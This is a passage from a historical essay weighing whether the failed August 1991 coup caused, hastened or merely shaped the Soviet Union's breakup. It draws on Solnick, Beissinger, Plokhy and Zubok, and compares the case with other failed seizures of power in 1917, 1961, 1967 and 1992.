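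3. Loyal officials see this and conclude that the organisation may not survive, in which case those who waited will get nothing.
4. They take what they can, which weakens the organisation further and convinces still more officials.

Suppose an official's career is worth 10 if his organisation survives and 0 if it collapses, and that he can take property worth 6 in either case. If nobody punishes theft, he takes the property once he thinks the chance of survival is below 0.6. If the centre catches half the thieves and leaves them with nothing, theft is worth 3 on average, and he stays loyal until he thinks the chance is below 0.3. Solnick uses China to show the effect of discipline. China's leaders also gave local officials a great deal of autonomy, but they kept the ability to monitor them and a reputation for punishing those who went too far.

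Solnick's main example is the Komsomol, the Communist Party's youth league. From 1987 its leaders let local branches manage their own finances, and by 1989 the budgets at each level were almost completely separate. The league's first secretary told him in March 1991 that republic branches that left could not claim a share of the central committee's investments. By then the Lithuanian and Estonian branches had already closed or broken away.

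This run started long before the coup, and so did a similar one in industry. An American Affairs review of work by the historian Vladislav Zubok traces the looting of state enterprises to an enterprise law that Gorbachev introduced in the 1980s. Solnick's other two case studies are of job assignments for graduates and military conscription, and under his theory reform would make both systems fail with or without a coup.

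Solnick's evidence for the months after August is much thinner. He mentions the Party's efforts to hide its central funds and says that nobody may ever know what happened to its regional property. The Party's treasurer, Nikolai Kruchina, killed himself shortly after the coup.

Better evidence comes from the Komsomol's last conference, in late September. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the league still had more than 100,000 full-time employees, 4,500 committees, a publishing house and a chain of youth hotels. A Moscow delegate admitted to the newspaper that there was "a battle going on in the corridors" over how to divide these. Some reporters from the league's own publications suspected that its leaders were dissolving it to take its assets. The Moscow Times' *The Young and Not So Young Komsomol* reports that the delegates voted to dissolve the league on 28 September.

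The conference shows officials competing for property after the coup, but the Komsomol had already been disintegrating for four years, and the conference doesn't establish that the coup started a run on state property anywhere else. The coup did remove people who might have punished officials for taking that property, since the KGB was losing its powers and the Party had been suspended.

The comparison also works for the republics, although Solnick's main cases concern organisations within the state. Each republic's leaders could take over the taxes, banks and troops on their territory, and each had less reason to wait once others had begun. Yegor Gaidar, the Russian reformer, later said that the Soviet government had lost control of its money because fifteen republic central banks were operating. On 24 August, Ukraine's parliament claimed authority over the Soviet forces on its territory,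 and on 6 December it adopted a new military oath. A week later Kravchuk declared himself commander-in-chief of an army he intended to form from those forces.

Solnick mentions that a hierarchy can also break down when a rival superior appears and subordinates can choose whom to obey. This describes Soviet ministries in Moscow after 24 August rather well. Their officials did not have to steal or desert, because Yeltsin's government was already offering to take over their ministries and their jobs.

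### Ukraine's votes in March and December

Voters throughout Ukraine answered two questions in March 1991 and a third in December, on almost the same turnout.

| Date | What voters were asked | Turnout | Yes, as a share of valid votes | Yes, as a share of registered voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Whether it was necessary to preserve the Soviet Union as a renewed federation of equal sovereign republics that fully guaranteed the rights of people of every nationality | 83.5% | 71.5% | 59% |
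| 17 March | Whether Ukraine should be part of a Union of Soviet Sovereign States on the basis of its own Declaration of State Sovereignty | 83.5% | 81.7% | 67% |
| 1 December | "Do you confirm the Act of Declaration of Independence of Ukraine?" | 84.2% | 92.3% | 76% |

About 22.1 million people voted yes to the first question and 28.8 million voted yes in December, out of some 37.9 million registered voters. Even if everyone who had not voted yes in March did so in December, at least 13 million people must have supported both the renewed Union and independence. (This assumes that the electorate barely changed in nine months.)

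Some of these voters probably saw no contradiction. The second March question, which got more support than the first, tied membership of the Union to a declaration that claimed for Ukraine its own army and security service. Someone who wanted a very loose union could vote for it in March and for independence in December without changing their view much. Before the December vote, Gorbachev told President George H. W. Bush that he would not necessarily regard a yes as a break with the new union.

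Voters' choices had also changed. In March, only three western regions of Ukraine voted on independence, and 88% there said yes. In December, voters could accept or reject independence, but they could not choose the union they had supported in March, because nobody had yet agreed on one. The text of the independence act appeared on the ballot above the question.

The campaigns also differed greatly. In March the Ukrainian Party campaigned for a yes vote on the Union, and the city authorities in Chernihiv banned a rally by Rukh, the main pro-independence movement. By December most of the media and all six presidential candidates supported independence.

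None of this makes the December result doubtful. A majority of voters in every region voted yes, including 84% in Donetsk and 54% in Crimea, as did about 55% of ethnic Russians. But Crimea's yes voters were only 37% of its electorate, so support there was much weaker than the national figure suggests.

Polls taken between the two votes showed 63% support for a yes in September, 77% in early October and 88% by mid-November. Support kept growing through the autumn as the campaign went on and the Soviet economy deteriorated. This suggests that the coup did not raise support simply by revealing Moscow's weakness, since most of the rise would then probably have come in late August. People interviewed in Kyiv on voting day mostly gave economic reasons, such as sending money to Moscow and getting nothing back. No poll asked the same question before the coup, so the size of any immediate effect is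 unknown.

### The attempt to build another union

Gorbachev spent the autumn trying to replace the New Union Treaty. He worked mainly through the State Council, a body created by the Soviet legislature in early September, where he and the leaders of the participating republics made decisions jointly. Its first important decision, on 6 September, was to recognise the independence of the Baltic states.

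On 18 October eight republics signed a treaty on an economic community. The political treaty was harder to agree on because Gorbachev wanted the new union to be a state with a president, while Yeltsin increasingly wanted something looser. On 14 November Gorbachev and the leaders of seven republics (Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and the other four in Central Asia) settled on a "Union of Sovereign States", which they described as a confederative democratic state. Under the July draft, the republics would still have joined a federation, with a constitution to follow.

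The agreement lasted eleven days. On 25 November, when Gorbachev expected the leaders to initial the text, Yeltsin said that Russia's parliament would not accept a single state, and the other leaders wanted to consult their own parliaments first. Gorbachev walked out and later returned, but nobody initialled the treaty.

Ukraine had stayed away from these negotiations because Kravchuk would not discuss a new union until after the referendum. In the week before the vote, Yeltsin told *Izvestia* that Russia would not sign if Ukraine stayed out. He told Bush by telephone that Russia and Belarus would otherwise have two votes in the union against five for the Muslim republics. Ukraine's refusal could therefore end the plan for a union, since there was no point in one without Russia.

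Ukrainians voted for independence on 1 December, and the next day Kravchuk declared that "the process to form a new union has come to an end". Yeltsin recognised Ukraine's independence the same day. The historian Mark Kramer argues that Yeltsin had been willing to let the Baltic states, Georgia and Moldova leave but had wanted to keep the other republics together, which after the referendum would have required massive force against Ukraine. Yeltsin's conduct at the 25 November meeting suggests that he was already less attached to the Union than Kramer's account implies.

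On 7 December Yeltsin, Kravchuk and Stanislav Shushkevich, the leader of Belarus, met at a government hunting lodge in the Belovezha forest in western Belarus. By the participants' accounts, Yeltsin passed on Gorbachev's offer of a place in the new union and Kravchuk turned it down. On 8 December they signed an agreement that declared the Soviet Union was "ceasing its existence" and created the Commonwealth of Independent States.

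The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus based their authority to dissolve the Soviet Union on the 1922 treaty that created it. Their republics were three of its four founders, and the fourth, a federation in the Caucasus, had been dissolved in 1936. Gorbachev replied that three leaders could not abolish a state of fifteen republics. Soviet law gave them no such power, so he had a reasonable legal case, but he could not enforce it. He appealed to the army's senior commanders on 10 December, and the next day Yeltsin spoke to them and won them over. Russia's parliament approved the agreement on 12 December by 188 votes to 6.

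The Commonwealth avoided much of the commitment problem because it required little trust among its members. It had no president, parliament or citizenship. Its members recognised one another's borders, and any of them could leave on a year's notice. The main exception was a joint command for nuclear weapons, which four of the new states had on their territory.

The Central Asian leaders had not been consulted on the Belovezha agreement. A few days after it was signed, they met in Turkmenistan and asked to join as equal founders rather than as late additions to a group of three Slavic states. On 21 December the leaders of eleven republics signed a declaration at Alma-Ata confirming that the Soviet Union would cease to exist. Georgia and the Baltic states stayed out. The signatories also supported Russia's claim to the Soviet seat at the United Nations. The declaration largely answered Gorbachev's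 objection, because every republic still in the Union had now agreed to end it.

Gorbachev resigned on television on the evening of 25 December. He said that a policy of breaking up the country had won and that he could not agree with it. He then handed control of the nuclear weapons to Yeltsin, and within the hour workers at the Kremlin lowered the Soviet flag.

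## Whether the Soviet Union would have broken up without the coup

After the coup failed, Russia took over the Soviet ministries and most of the republics declared independence, but the Soviet Union was already falling apart and might have ended at about the same time for other reasons. Historians make four different claims about this that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | What would have happened without the coup | Evidence that would support it |
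|---|---|---|
| The coup caused the collapse | Most of the republics would have stayed in one state for years | Republic leaders meant to keep the treaty, and the centre could have paid its way under it |
| The coup hastened the collapse | The Union would have broken into the same fifteen states, but later | Republics were already leaving, and left faster after August |
| The coup decided the form of the collapse | The old Union would have ended anyway, but something else would have replaced it | Leaders had accepted an alternative that the coup made impossible |
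| The coup merely coincided with the collapse | The Union would have broken up by about the end of 1991 | Leaders were following plans they had made before August, at the same pace |

All four are counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened without some event, and they depend on which event one removes. If the plotters had merely lost their nerve on 18 August, the heads of the army and the KGB would still have hated the treaty and might have tried again in September. To rule out the coup, one must suppose at least that the plotters hesitate, the leaders sign the treaty, and Gorbachev then dismisses the plotters, as he had already discussed with Yeltsin and Nazarbayev.

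### The decline before August

The Soviet state fixed most prices and seldom changed them. A metro ride cost five kopecks from 1961 to 1991, according to The Lamp's *Fireworks in Daylight*, a review of Robert Service's history by a reporter who lived in Moscow at the time. In the late 1980s wages rose faster than the supply of goods, so people queued for what there was and saved the money they could not spend. Freeing prices would cause severe inflation as people spent those savings, but keeping prices fixed made the shortages worse.

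As a compromise, the government raised retail prices by about 60% on average in April 1991, but the queues remained. That summer a reporter saw angry crowds at tobacco kiosks because the state could not deliver cigarettes. Industrial output was also falling, according to DW's *Demise of a giant* (2011). Service writes that many people feared famine by the end of the year.

A contributor to History Today's *Could the Soviet Union Have Survived?* thinks the Soviet Union collapsed because of its economy alone, which could not support both a superpower's army and a good standard of living. The political scientist Mark Beissinger argues well against this view in *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism* (2009). China, Vietnam, North Korea and Cuba had equally irrational economies, but their Communist regimes survived. He thinks the main difference is that they never liberalised their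 politics as Gorbachev did. Economic failure also does not explain why the Soviet Union split along the borders of its republics.

Some republics were clearly leaving the Soviet Union. Lithuania and Georgia had declared independence before the coup. In Estonia, according to the Wilson Center's *Gathering Voices*, the independence movement appeared in August 1987 and reached its height by March 1990, seventeen months before the coup.

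Moscow had also tried force and failed. In January 1991 Soviet troops and security forces killed fourteen civilians in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. The Lamp's reporter, who was at the television station during the shooting, writes that officials later blamed the deaths on traffic accidents. A week later Soviet special police attacked the Latvian interior ministry in Riga, and five people died. Both republics' governments stayed in office.

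The historian Vladislav Zubok argues that Gorbachev made the worst available choice over Vilnius. Gorbachev seemed to encourage force and then denied responsibility for it, which demoralised the conservatives and left the army feeling betrayed. Vilnius and Riga are therefore strong evidence that Gorbachev would not hold the Baltic republics by force, but weaker evidence that nobody could have, since Moscow stopped using force so soon.

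### Beissinger's count of protests

The best quantitative evidence of decline comes from Beissinger's *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State*, which uses press reports to compile a record of protests across the Soviet Union. In a review, Förster (2013) gives the totals as 6,663 demonstrations and 2,177 violent mass events between January 1987 and December 1992. From 1965 to 1986, Beissinger found 185 demonstrations and 50 violent events. Demonstrations thus rose from about eight a year to about 1,100.

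The increase is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the press could not report most protests in the 1970s. The later total also includes sixteen months after the coup, so it cannot show on its own how much protest had grown by August 1991.

The largest protests took place years before the coup. In February 1988 up to a million people demonstrated in Yerevan, the Armenian capital, over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan. Beissinger judges that by early 1989 Moscow had in effect lost control of events in Armenia and Azerbaijan, and that nationalist movements dominated the Baltic republics. That August up to a million people held hands across the Baltic republics in support of independence.

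Beissinger also sorted the demonstrations by demand. Those with nationalist but no democratic demands were almost three times as frequent as those with democratic but no nationalist demands, and drew ten times as many participants. The gap between nationalist and economic protests was wider still, even though living standards were falling sharply. So although shortages made people angry, nationalism brought far more of them into the streets.

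He thinks these movements succeeded because they fed on one another, in what he calls a tide of nationalism:

1. A movement in one republic defied Moscow and got away with it.
2. People in other republics concluded that they could do the same, and copied its methods and slogans.
3. The successful movements deliberately helped the new ones, since Moscow would find it harder to suppress many republics than one.
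4. Moscow sent the same troops from one crisis to the next, and they became exhausted and demoralised.

Most of the officers who commanded key units in August had helped to put down nationalist unrest elsewhere, and Beissinger doubts that their refusal to use force in Moscow was an accident. He also regards the coup as a conservative reaction to the unrest. If he is right, the coup and its failure were partly results of the Soviet collapse, as well as causes of its last stage.

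Beissinger nevertheless rejects the idea that the break-up was inevitable. He warns that people call the Soviet Union incapable of surviving mainly because it did not survive, and writes that "in history winners take all, including the explanation of their own victory". He thinks repression could easily have stopped the movements in 1988 or early 1989.

His best illustration is an article that the political scientist David Laitin wrote on the eve of the coup, criticising "the unjustifiable assumption" that the Soviet Union was heading for dissolution. Laitin then had to add a postscript admitting that the image of a rotting empire now seemed intuitively correct. His change of mind shows how hard it was to regard the collapse as certain in early August, but the Union may still have been in danger, since most experts had also failed to foresee the upheavals of 1988 to 1990.

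The protest data explain the departure of the Baltic and Caucasian republics much better than that of Central Asia, where nationalist protest was weak and leaders kept negotiating until the end. Something else must explain why the republics that had stayed in the Union also became independent.

### The case that the coup was decisive

On 18 August the leaders of several republics were two days from signing a treaty that would have kept them in one country. The six republics that boycotted the March referendum had about 7% of the Soviet population, so the Union could have lost all of them and remained a very large state.

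The Party, the KGB, the army and the Union ministries were also still in place before the coup. Dunlop blames the coup for the dissolution in December because it compromised these institutions. Hahn calls the coup the direct cause of the collapse and adds that moderates on both sides seemed to have just broken the previous winter's deadlock, which had threatened civil war.

The weakness of this case is that the people who ran the institutions able to enforce a union did not want this one. Gorbachev might have solved this by replacing them, but he would then have needed their successors to restrain republics that refused to pay their taxes. He seems unlikely to have given that order after Vilnius.

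### Five explanations

Serhii Plokhy, a historian at Harvard, thinks the relationship between Russia and Ukraine was decisive. In a talk transcribed as Carnegie Council's *The Last Empire* (2014), he argues that the Union fell because these two republics, its largest, could not agree on how to live together, and Yeltsin would not sign a new union treaty without Ukraine. He also sees the collapse as part of the long decline of empires, which rulers give up once the provinces cost more than they bring in. He describes Gennady Burbulis, Yeltsin's closest adviser, telling Yeltsin on a beach in Sochi that Russia could not afford to carry the other republics through economic reform.

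Plokhy's strongest evidence is that the union ended within three weeks of the Ukrainian referendum, although leaders had been negotiating its future since April. His account is weaker for the period before the coup. He says that Yeltsin had already made Russia's signature conditional on Ukraine's, but Yeltsin was ready to sign on 20 August even though Ukraine had postponed its decision. Either Yeltsin expected Ukraine to follow, or the condition was less firm than it became in November. Plokhy also reports that some of Gorbachev's associates believed a quick deal with Yeltsin after the coup could have preserved a confederation with much the same members.

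Rodric Braithwaite, the British ambassador in Moscow at the time, has the opposite objection. In openDemocracy's *Serhii Plokhy, 'The Last Empire'*, he agrees that Ukraine was crucial but thinks the last six months were only the final stage of the collapse. By then, he writes, people were asking only how the Soviet Union would fall apart, not whether it would. He remembers thousands of demonstrators under the blue and yellow flag in Kyiv in June 1990, when his driver, a KGB man, remarked that they were just getting into practice. Braithwaite was well placed to see this, but he was writing 23 years later, when he already knew the outcome.

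Zubok (2021), in *Collapse*, blames Gorbachev's reforms for the Soviet breakup. The historian Sergey Radchenko singles out two of them in his review of the book, *A ship without a captain* (Engelsberg Ideas). The enterprise law gave managers a legal way to loot the state, and "self-accounting" gave the republics their own budgets, which Zubok compares to a camouflaged bomb under Moscow's power. Zubok thinks Gorbachev should have appointed an economic junta with emergency powers in 1989, freed the markets and kept firm political control.

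A review in Persuasion summarises Zubok as concluding that the Soviet Union might have survived if it had opened more slowly and its leader had been less keen to devolve power. China is the best evidence for this view, since its Communist Party freed much of the economy and kept its power. But China had no republics with their own parliaments and a constitutional right to secede, and the protests in Yerevan began before most of Gorbachev's political reforms. Zubok's alternative would also have had to start by about 1989, so his argument suggests that the collapse was avoidable but that most of the damage was done before the plotters met.

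Radchenko questions another of Zubok's alternatives, a large programme of Western aid. He suspects the money would have gone straight into offshore accounts, given Gorbachev's habit of putting things off.

The strongest evidence for Henry Hale's argument that a dominant republic makes a federation more likely to collapse comes from the other two Communist federations in Europe. Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia each had one republic much larger than the rest, and both broke up between 1991 and 1992 without a failed coup in the capital. But Russia's size threatened the Soviet Union only once Russia had an elected parliament, in 1990, and then an elected president, so Hale's explanation also depends on Gorbachev's reforms.

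Stephen Cohen, an American historian of the Soviet Union, took the most optimistic view. In his 2004 article *Was the Soviet System Reformable?*, he argued that Gorbachev was already changing each main part of the system, including the Party's monopoly, the elected councils, the state economy and the union of republics. The Party had lost its monopoly, voters had chosen among real candidates, and republic leaders had negotiated a new union. Gorbachev agreed, telling DW in 2011 that the Union could and should have been saved.

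The difficulty with Cohen's argument is that a political system can be reformable while the state it governs is not. Free elections were among the most successful reforms, and they gave Yeltsin and the Baltic nationalists the offices from which they challenged the Union. The new treaty never took effect, so it was never tested.

Robert Service's 2026 history gives the coup the most weight of the five. According to Sebestyen, Service treats it as the key moment, and Sebestyen adds that the plotters brought forward everything they feared. Pan Macmillan, Service's publisher, says the coup "hastened" the fall. The best evidence for this is that within days of the coup's collapse, Yeltsin had suspended the Party in Russia and Ukraine had declared independence.

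Service also thinks the plotters were right that disaster was coming unless someone repaired the damage from Gorbachev's policies. This makes it harder to know how much the coup changed. A state facing hunger and inflation might have broken up in 1992 even without the coup, and if the coup did hasten the collapse, it could have done so by months or by decades.

### If the leaders had signed on 20 August

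The disagreement is easier to see by following the treaty forward from a signing ceremony that took place as planned:

1. Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and perhaps two others sign on 20 August.
2. Gorbachev replaces the prime minister and the heads of the army, the KGB and the police.
3. The rest of the eight republics that had accepted the text sign in the autumn.
4. Ukraine's parliament decides, at some point after mid-September, whether to join.
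5. If Ukraine refuses, Russia decides whether to stay without it.
6. The members adopt a constitution, elect a Union president and pay the centre the taxes they have agreed.

Few historians doubt that the first three steps were possible. They disagree about the fourth and fifth, because Ukraine's and Russia's actions after the coup do not show what they would have done without it.

Ukraine might have joined. Its voters had endorsed a looser union in March, and Kravchuk gave the loss of trust as a reason for refusing in December. But parliament had already claimed Ukraine's right to its own army, and in July 1991 it had called a presidential election for 1 December. Candidates would have spent the autumn competing over who would best defend Ukraine's sovereignty, and a treaty that gave some of it to Moscow would have been the obvious target.

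A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on these two steps. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the first three steps go to plan, and a 60% chance that the constitution, elections and taxes work once membership is settled. If *u* is the chance that Ukraine joins and *r* is the chance that Russia stays if Ukraine doesn't, the chance that the new union survives is 0.9 × (*u* + (1 − *u*) × *r*) × 0.6.

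| View of Ukraine and Russia | Ukraine joins (*u*) | Russia stays if Ukraine refuses (*r*) | New union survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Middling | 40% | 30% | 31% |
| Optimistic | 60% | 60% | 45% |

The pessimistic row is close to Plokhy's view and the optimistic row to Cohen's. Even the optimistic estimate is below 50%, because the last step is doubtful too. The new union would have depended for its taxes on governments that had spent the previous year withholding money from the old one. If the last step were 90% likely, the optimistic estimate would rise to 68%. A historian who believes that the coup caused the collapse has to be optimistic about Ukraine, Russia and the taxes.

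### Which claim the evidence supports

The weakest claim is that the coup merely coincided with the collapse. Ukraine's declaration of independence begins by citing the "mortal danger" that the coup had created, and the Russian government justified taking over the Soviet economic ministries by citing the Soviet cabinet's part in the coup. These reasons may have been partly pretexts, but neither government had been able to take these steps before August.

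The evidence indicates that the coup hastened the Baltic republics' departure. They had been trying to leave since 1990, and Moscow recognised their independence sixteen days after the coup failed. The coup probably also hastened the departure of Georgia, Armenia and Moldova.

For the other nine republics, the best-supported claim is that the coup determined how the union collapsed. Before the coup, Gorbachev and the republics' leaders had already agreed to replace the 1922 union with a smaller, looser one. The coup discredited the central government and made Russia dominant, which made the agreed replacement much harder to achieve, and fifteen independent states emerged within four months. It seems more likely than not that the new union would also have broken up, perhaps after a few years, but this rests mainly on a guess about Ukraine.

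Kravchuk's papers from July and August 1991 could change this judgement. If they showed that he intended to sign the union treaty in the autumn and expected parliament to agree, the claim that the coup caused the collapse would be much stronger. If they showed that he was only delaying until the presidential election, the coup would have shortened the Union's life by a few months, or at most a few years.

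## Other failed seizures of power that brought down a political order

Political orders also ended after failed seizures of power in Russia in 1917, French Algeria in 1961, Greece in 1967 and Venezuela in 1992. The Soviet case may still have been unusual, because the Soviet Union had fifteen republics with their own parliaments.

This section compares these cases with August 1991 by asking whether the attackers came from the coercive institutions (the army, police and secret police), who defeated them, whether a rival authority was ready to benefit, and how long the political order lasted afterwards and who ended it.

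### Kornilov and the Provisional Government, 1917

After the tsar abdicated in March 1917, a Provisional Government was to run Russia until an elected assembly could write a constitution. It shared power in the capital, Petrograd, with the Petrograd Soviet, a council elected by workers and soldiers. The Soviet could overrule the government's generals. When General Lavr Kornilov, who commanded the Petrograd garrison, ordered his men to fire on demonstrators that spring, the Soviet countermanded the order.

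In July armed workers and soldiers demanded that the Soviet take power. The government responded by arresting leading members of the Bolsheviks, Lenin's radical socialist party. Alexander Kerensky, a socialist lawyer, became prime minister on 21 July and made Kornilov commander-in-chief ten days later. (Dates follow the modern calendar, then thirteen days ahead of Russia's.) According to 1914-1918-online's *Kornilov, Lavr Georgievich* (2014), Kornilov wanted to put railways and arms factories under martial law and to restore the death penalty for civilians. Kerensky sympathised but feared how the left would react.

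The two men then fell out in four steps, as Orton (2021), in *Unravelling the “Kornilov Affair”*, tells it:

1. In early September Kerensky's deputy war minister, Boris Savinkov, asked Kornilov for a cavalry corps to impose martial law in Petrograd, where the government expected a Bolshevik rising.
2. Vladimir Lvov, a former minister, visited both men as a go-between. Kornilov thought that Lvov was bringing him Kerensky's offer of supreme power, and Kerensky thought that Lvov was bringing him Kornilov's demand for it.
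3. On 8 September Kerensky questioned Kornilov by teleprinter while pretending to be Lvov, and took his answers as proof of a plot.
4. Kerensky dismissed Kornilov the next day. Kornilov refused to go, and the cavalry, under General Alexander Krymov, kept moving towards Petrograd.

Orton, a blogger who follows the historian Richard Pipes's interpretation, concludes that Kerensky invented the plot to discredit a popular rival. Other historians think that Kornilov planned a coup. Harvey Asher, whose view 1914-1918-online summarises, argues that Kornilov may have wanted the government's approval but was prepared to continue without it. Asher's view seems to fit the events best, because Kornilov refused to accept his dismissal. But most of the witnesses were trying to avoid blame for what happened next, so the intentions of both Kerensky and Kornilov remain uncertain.

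Kerensky had turned against his own high command, so he needed others to protect him. The Soviet formed a defence committee, which the Bolsheviks joined. Socialist Worker's *How Kornilov was defeated* quotes Nikolai Sukhanov, a member of a rival socialist party, who thought the committee "impotent" without the Bolsheviks because they had the only large, disciplined organisation among the city's workers and soldiers. Siegelbaum, in *Kornilov Affair*, credits the defence to Red Guards (armed workers), parts of the garrison, and railway workers who stopped the trains carrying Kornilov's troops.

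Orton denies that Bolshevik arms or agitators halted the cavalry and says Krymov simply obeyed Kerensky's order to stop. Either way, there was very little fighting. Krymov shot himself on 13 September, and Kornilov was under arrest a day later.

Kerensky lost support on both sides after defeating Kornilov. Two generals refused to replace Kornilov, so Kerensky had to tell the army to go on obeying a man he had just accused of treason. Ordinary soldiers, meanwhile, suspected all their officers. *The History of the Russian Revolution*, by Trotsky, quotes an official on the western front who reported that men were refusing orders as "Kornilov orders".

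The Bolsheviks gained the most. The authorities released most of those they had jailed in July, including Leon Trotsky, and the Red Guards kept their weapons. Kowalski notes in *October Revolution* that the party won majorities in the Petrograd Soviet on 13 September and in the Moscow Soviet five days later.

On 7 November, eight weeks after Kornilov's arrest, the Bolsheviks overthrew the government. Kerensky escaped to find troops and returned with about 700 men, mostly cavalry from the corps that Krymov had led in September. About 5,000 Bolshevik supporters defeated them outside the city.

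### Were the Bolsheviks already winning?

Trotsky's figures give some reason to doubt that Kornilov's revolt made the Bolsheviks' victory possible. On 2 September, a week before the revolt, the Bolsheviks won almost 200,000 of about 550,000 votes in Petrograd's city election. As a Bolshevik leader, Trotsky wanted to show that the masses were coming over to the party, but he also says Kornilov gave this movement a "powerful impetus", so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the earlier gains.

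The World Socialist Web Site (2017) reports that by mid-August the Bolsheviks' organisation among soldiers had largely recovered from the July arrests. In *The Bolsheviks come to power* (2017), the historian Alexander Rabinowitch also describes a Bolshevik resurgence before he turns to Kornilov's rise. On his order of events, Kornilov's revolt can explain only part of the party's growth.

Bolshevik support grew faster in Moscow's elections, but the results are harder to interpret. Between the summer and early October, the Bolshevik vote there rose from 75,000 to 198,000 and the party's share from about 12% to 52%, while total votes fell from roughly 650,000 to 380,000. If turnout had not fallen, 198,000 votes would have been only about 30%, so much of the increase in its share came from moderate voters staying at home.

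The government was also in trouble before Kornilov moved. Miami University's *Civil War Dress Rehearsal* argues that a failed summer offensive had discredited Kerensky across the political spectrum. *The Age of World War*, a history textbook, treats the affair as "one more stage" in the government's loss of control over armed force.

The affair's clearest effect was to leave the government with few defenders in November. Orton thinks that angry officers would not rescue it a second time, which is plausible for many of them. But General Vladimir Cheremisov, who blocked Kerensky's attempts to gather troops at the northern front, was on bad terms with Kornilov, who had demanded Cheremisov's removal from another command that summer. Some commanders had evidently given up on Kerensky for other reasons.

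### The generals' putsch in Algiers, 1961

France had ruled Algeria since 1830 and governed the north as part of France. More than a million French settlers lived there. The National Liberation Front (FLN), the main Algerian independence movement, had been at war with France since 1954. In May 1958, settlers and officers who feared that the French government would give in to the FLN rebelled in Algiers, and the crisis brought General Charles de Gaulle back to power.

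De Gaulle then disappointed them. On 8 January 1961, three-quarters of voters in a French referendum approved self-determination for Algeria. On 11 April, de Gaulle defended withdrawal on economic grounds at a press conference, according to the European history archive CVCE (2011).

On the night of 21 April, four retired generals, Maurice Challe, Raoul Salan, André Zeller and Edmond Jouhaud, took over Algiers with the help of elite parachute units. They used the method that Singh recommends to plotters. *The Algiers Putsch* (Vaïsse, 2021) quotes their broadcast from the city's radio station: "The army has seized control of Algeria and the Sahara".

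That was untrue. France had about 500,000 soldiers in Algeria, and most of them were waiting to see what happened. On 23 April de Gaulle told them on television and radio to disobey the generals, and conscripts listened on transistor radios in their barracks. The commanders in Oran and Constantine, the other two main cities, did not join the rebellion. According to 20th Century Wars' *April 23, 1961*, the air force flew its transport planes to France so that the rebels could not use them for an invasion. The putsch was over by 26 April.

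The French state came out of this stronger. De Gaulle governed with emergency powers until September, and the following year voters approved direct elections for the presidency. But French rule in Algeria, which the generals had acted to preserve, ended. French and Algerian negotiators opened talks at Évian on 20 May 1961 and signed an agreement on 18 March 1962, and Algeria became independent that July.

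Country Studies, a handbook series from the US Library of Congress, calls the putsch the turning point in official attitudes to the war. The putsch had discredited the army, and de Gaulle was now ready to abandon the settlers, which no earlier French government had been able to do.

Chemins de mémoire's *1962*, from the French defence ministry's history site, supports the opposite view, dating the negotiations from the January referendum and saying that the putsch delayed them. The chronology favours this account. Before the putsch, France and the FLN had announced talks at Évian for 7 April, but the FLN withdrew after a French minister said he would also consult a rival Algerian movement. The talks that opened in May then stalled for months over control of the Sahara and its oil, a dispute that did not involve the generals.

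Historians still disagree about what de Gaulle originally intended. Chemins de mémoire's *De Gaulle and Algeria* questions whether he already wanted independence in 1959, when he made Michel Debré prime minister. Debré had run a newspaper that campaigned for French Algeria. If de Gaulle made up his mind late, the putsch could have mattered more, but he had publicly defended withdrawal ten days before it began.

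The putsch probably affected the settlers' fate more than it affected the date of independence. The army cut its presence in Algeria significantly afterwards, according to the Musée de l'Armée in Paris. The Secret Army Organisation (OAS), a terrorist group of settlers and former soldiers, tried to wreck the talks. It set off 19 bombs in Algiers the day before they opened, according to the Marxists Internet Archive. Its attacks grew worse after the agreement, while French troops had orders not to intervene. Almost all the settlers left (London Review of Books, 1999). They might have got better terms or more protection if the army had still been politically powerful.

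### King Constantine's counter-coup, 1967

On 21 April 1967 a group of middle-ranking Greek officers led by Colonel Georgios Papadopoulos seized power in Athens. King Constantine II, who was 26, reluctantly swore in their government and then began planning to remove it.

On 13 December the king flew to Kavala in northern Greece, where he expected army units under loyal generals to march on Thessaloniki, the country's second city. Most of the navy and air force were on his side. But the colonels had placed their own supporters among the middle-ranking officers who led the troops, and these officers arrested the generals. By the next morning he had left for Rome with his family.

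The Greek attempt, like the Soviet one, is an exception to Singh's finding that coups led from the top succeed more often. Constantine held the highest rank in the country, but a general's rank was of little use when his subordinates already took orders from someone else.

The colonels kept the monarchy at first. They appointed a regent, and their constitution, which voters approved under the dictatorship in September 1968, would have let the king return after parliamentary elections, but the colonels never held any. In May 1973 naval officers mutinied, and Papadopoulos accused the exiled king of involvement. On 1 June he declared a republic with himself as president, and on 29 July the government reported that 78.6% of voters had approved the change.

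Voters had no free choice in that referendum. The junta fell in July 1974, after it backed a coup in Cyprus and Turkey invaded the island. In a free referendum on 8 December 1974, held under an elected government, about 69% of Greek voters chose to remain a republic.

The counter-coup therefore failed to overthrow the regime, and the attacker's own institution, the monarchy, disappeared instead. This had happened in Greece before. In October 1923 royalist officers tried and failed to overthrow a government that republican officers had installed, and in March 1924 Greece became a republic. The monarchy returned in 1935.

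There is good reason to doubt that the 1967 attempt decided the monarchy's fate. Papadopoulos left the monarchy in place for more than five years and abolished it only after the naval mutiny. By 1974 voters could also blame Constantine for swearing in the colonels, or for his quarrel with an elected prime minister in 1965. He might have done no better by staying, since Italy's king kept his throne under Mussolini and Italians still voted to abolish the monarchy in 1946. But the failed counter-coup removed Constantine from the country, so he could not take part in the 1974 transition or take credit for it.

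### Venezuela, 1992

Two parties, Democratic Action and Copei, had alternated in the Venezuelan presidency since a dictatorship fell in 1958. In 1988 their candidates together won 93% of the vote. The winner, Carlos Andrés Pérez of Democratic Action, took office in February 1989 and raised petrol prices and bus fares. Riots followed in Caracas, and the security forces killed hundreds of people.

On 4 February 1992 Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez led a revolt of middle-ranking officers. They took several provincial cities but failed to capture the president in Caracas, and the official death toll was 32. The government let Chávez speak live on television to tell the remaining rebels to surrender. He did so in a broadcast that made him famous, taking responsibility for the failure and saying that the rebels had not achieved their goals "for now".

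Other officers attempted another coup on 27 November while Chávez was in prison, and about 170 people died. Loyal troops had repelled the February attack, and under the model of repeated attacks that defeat should have discouraged another so soon. The November plotters either thought Pérez had grown weaker since February or cared less about their chances than the model assumes.

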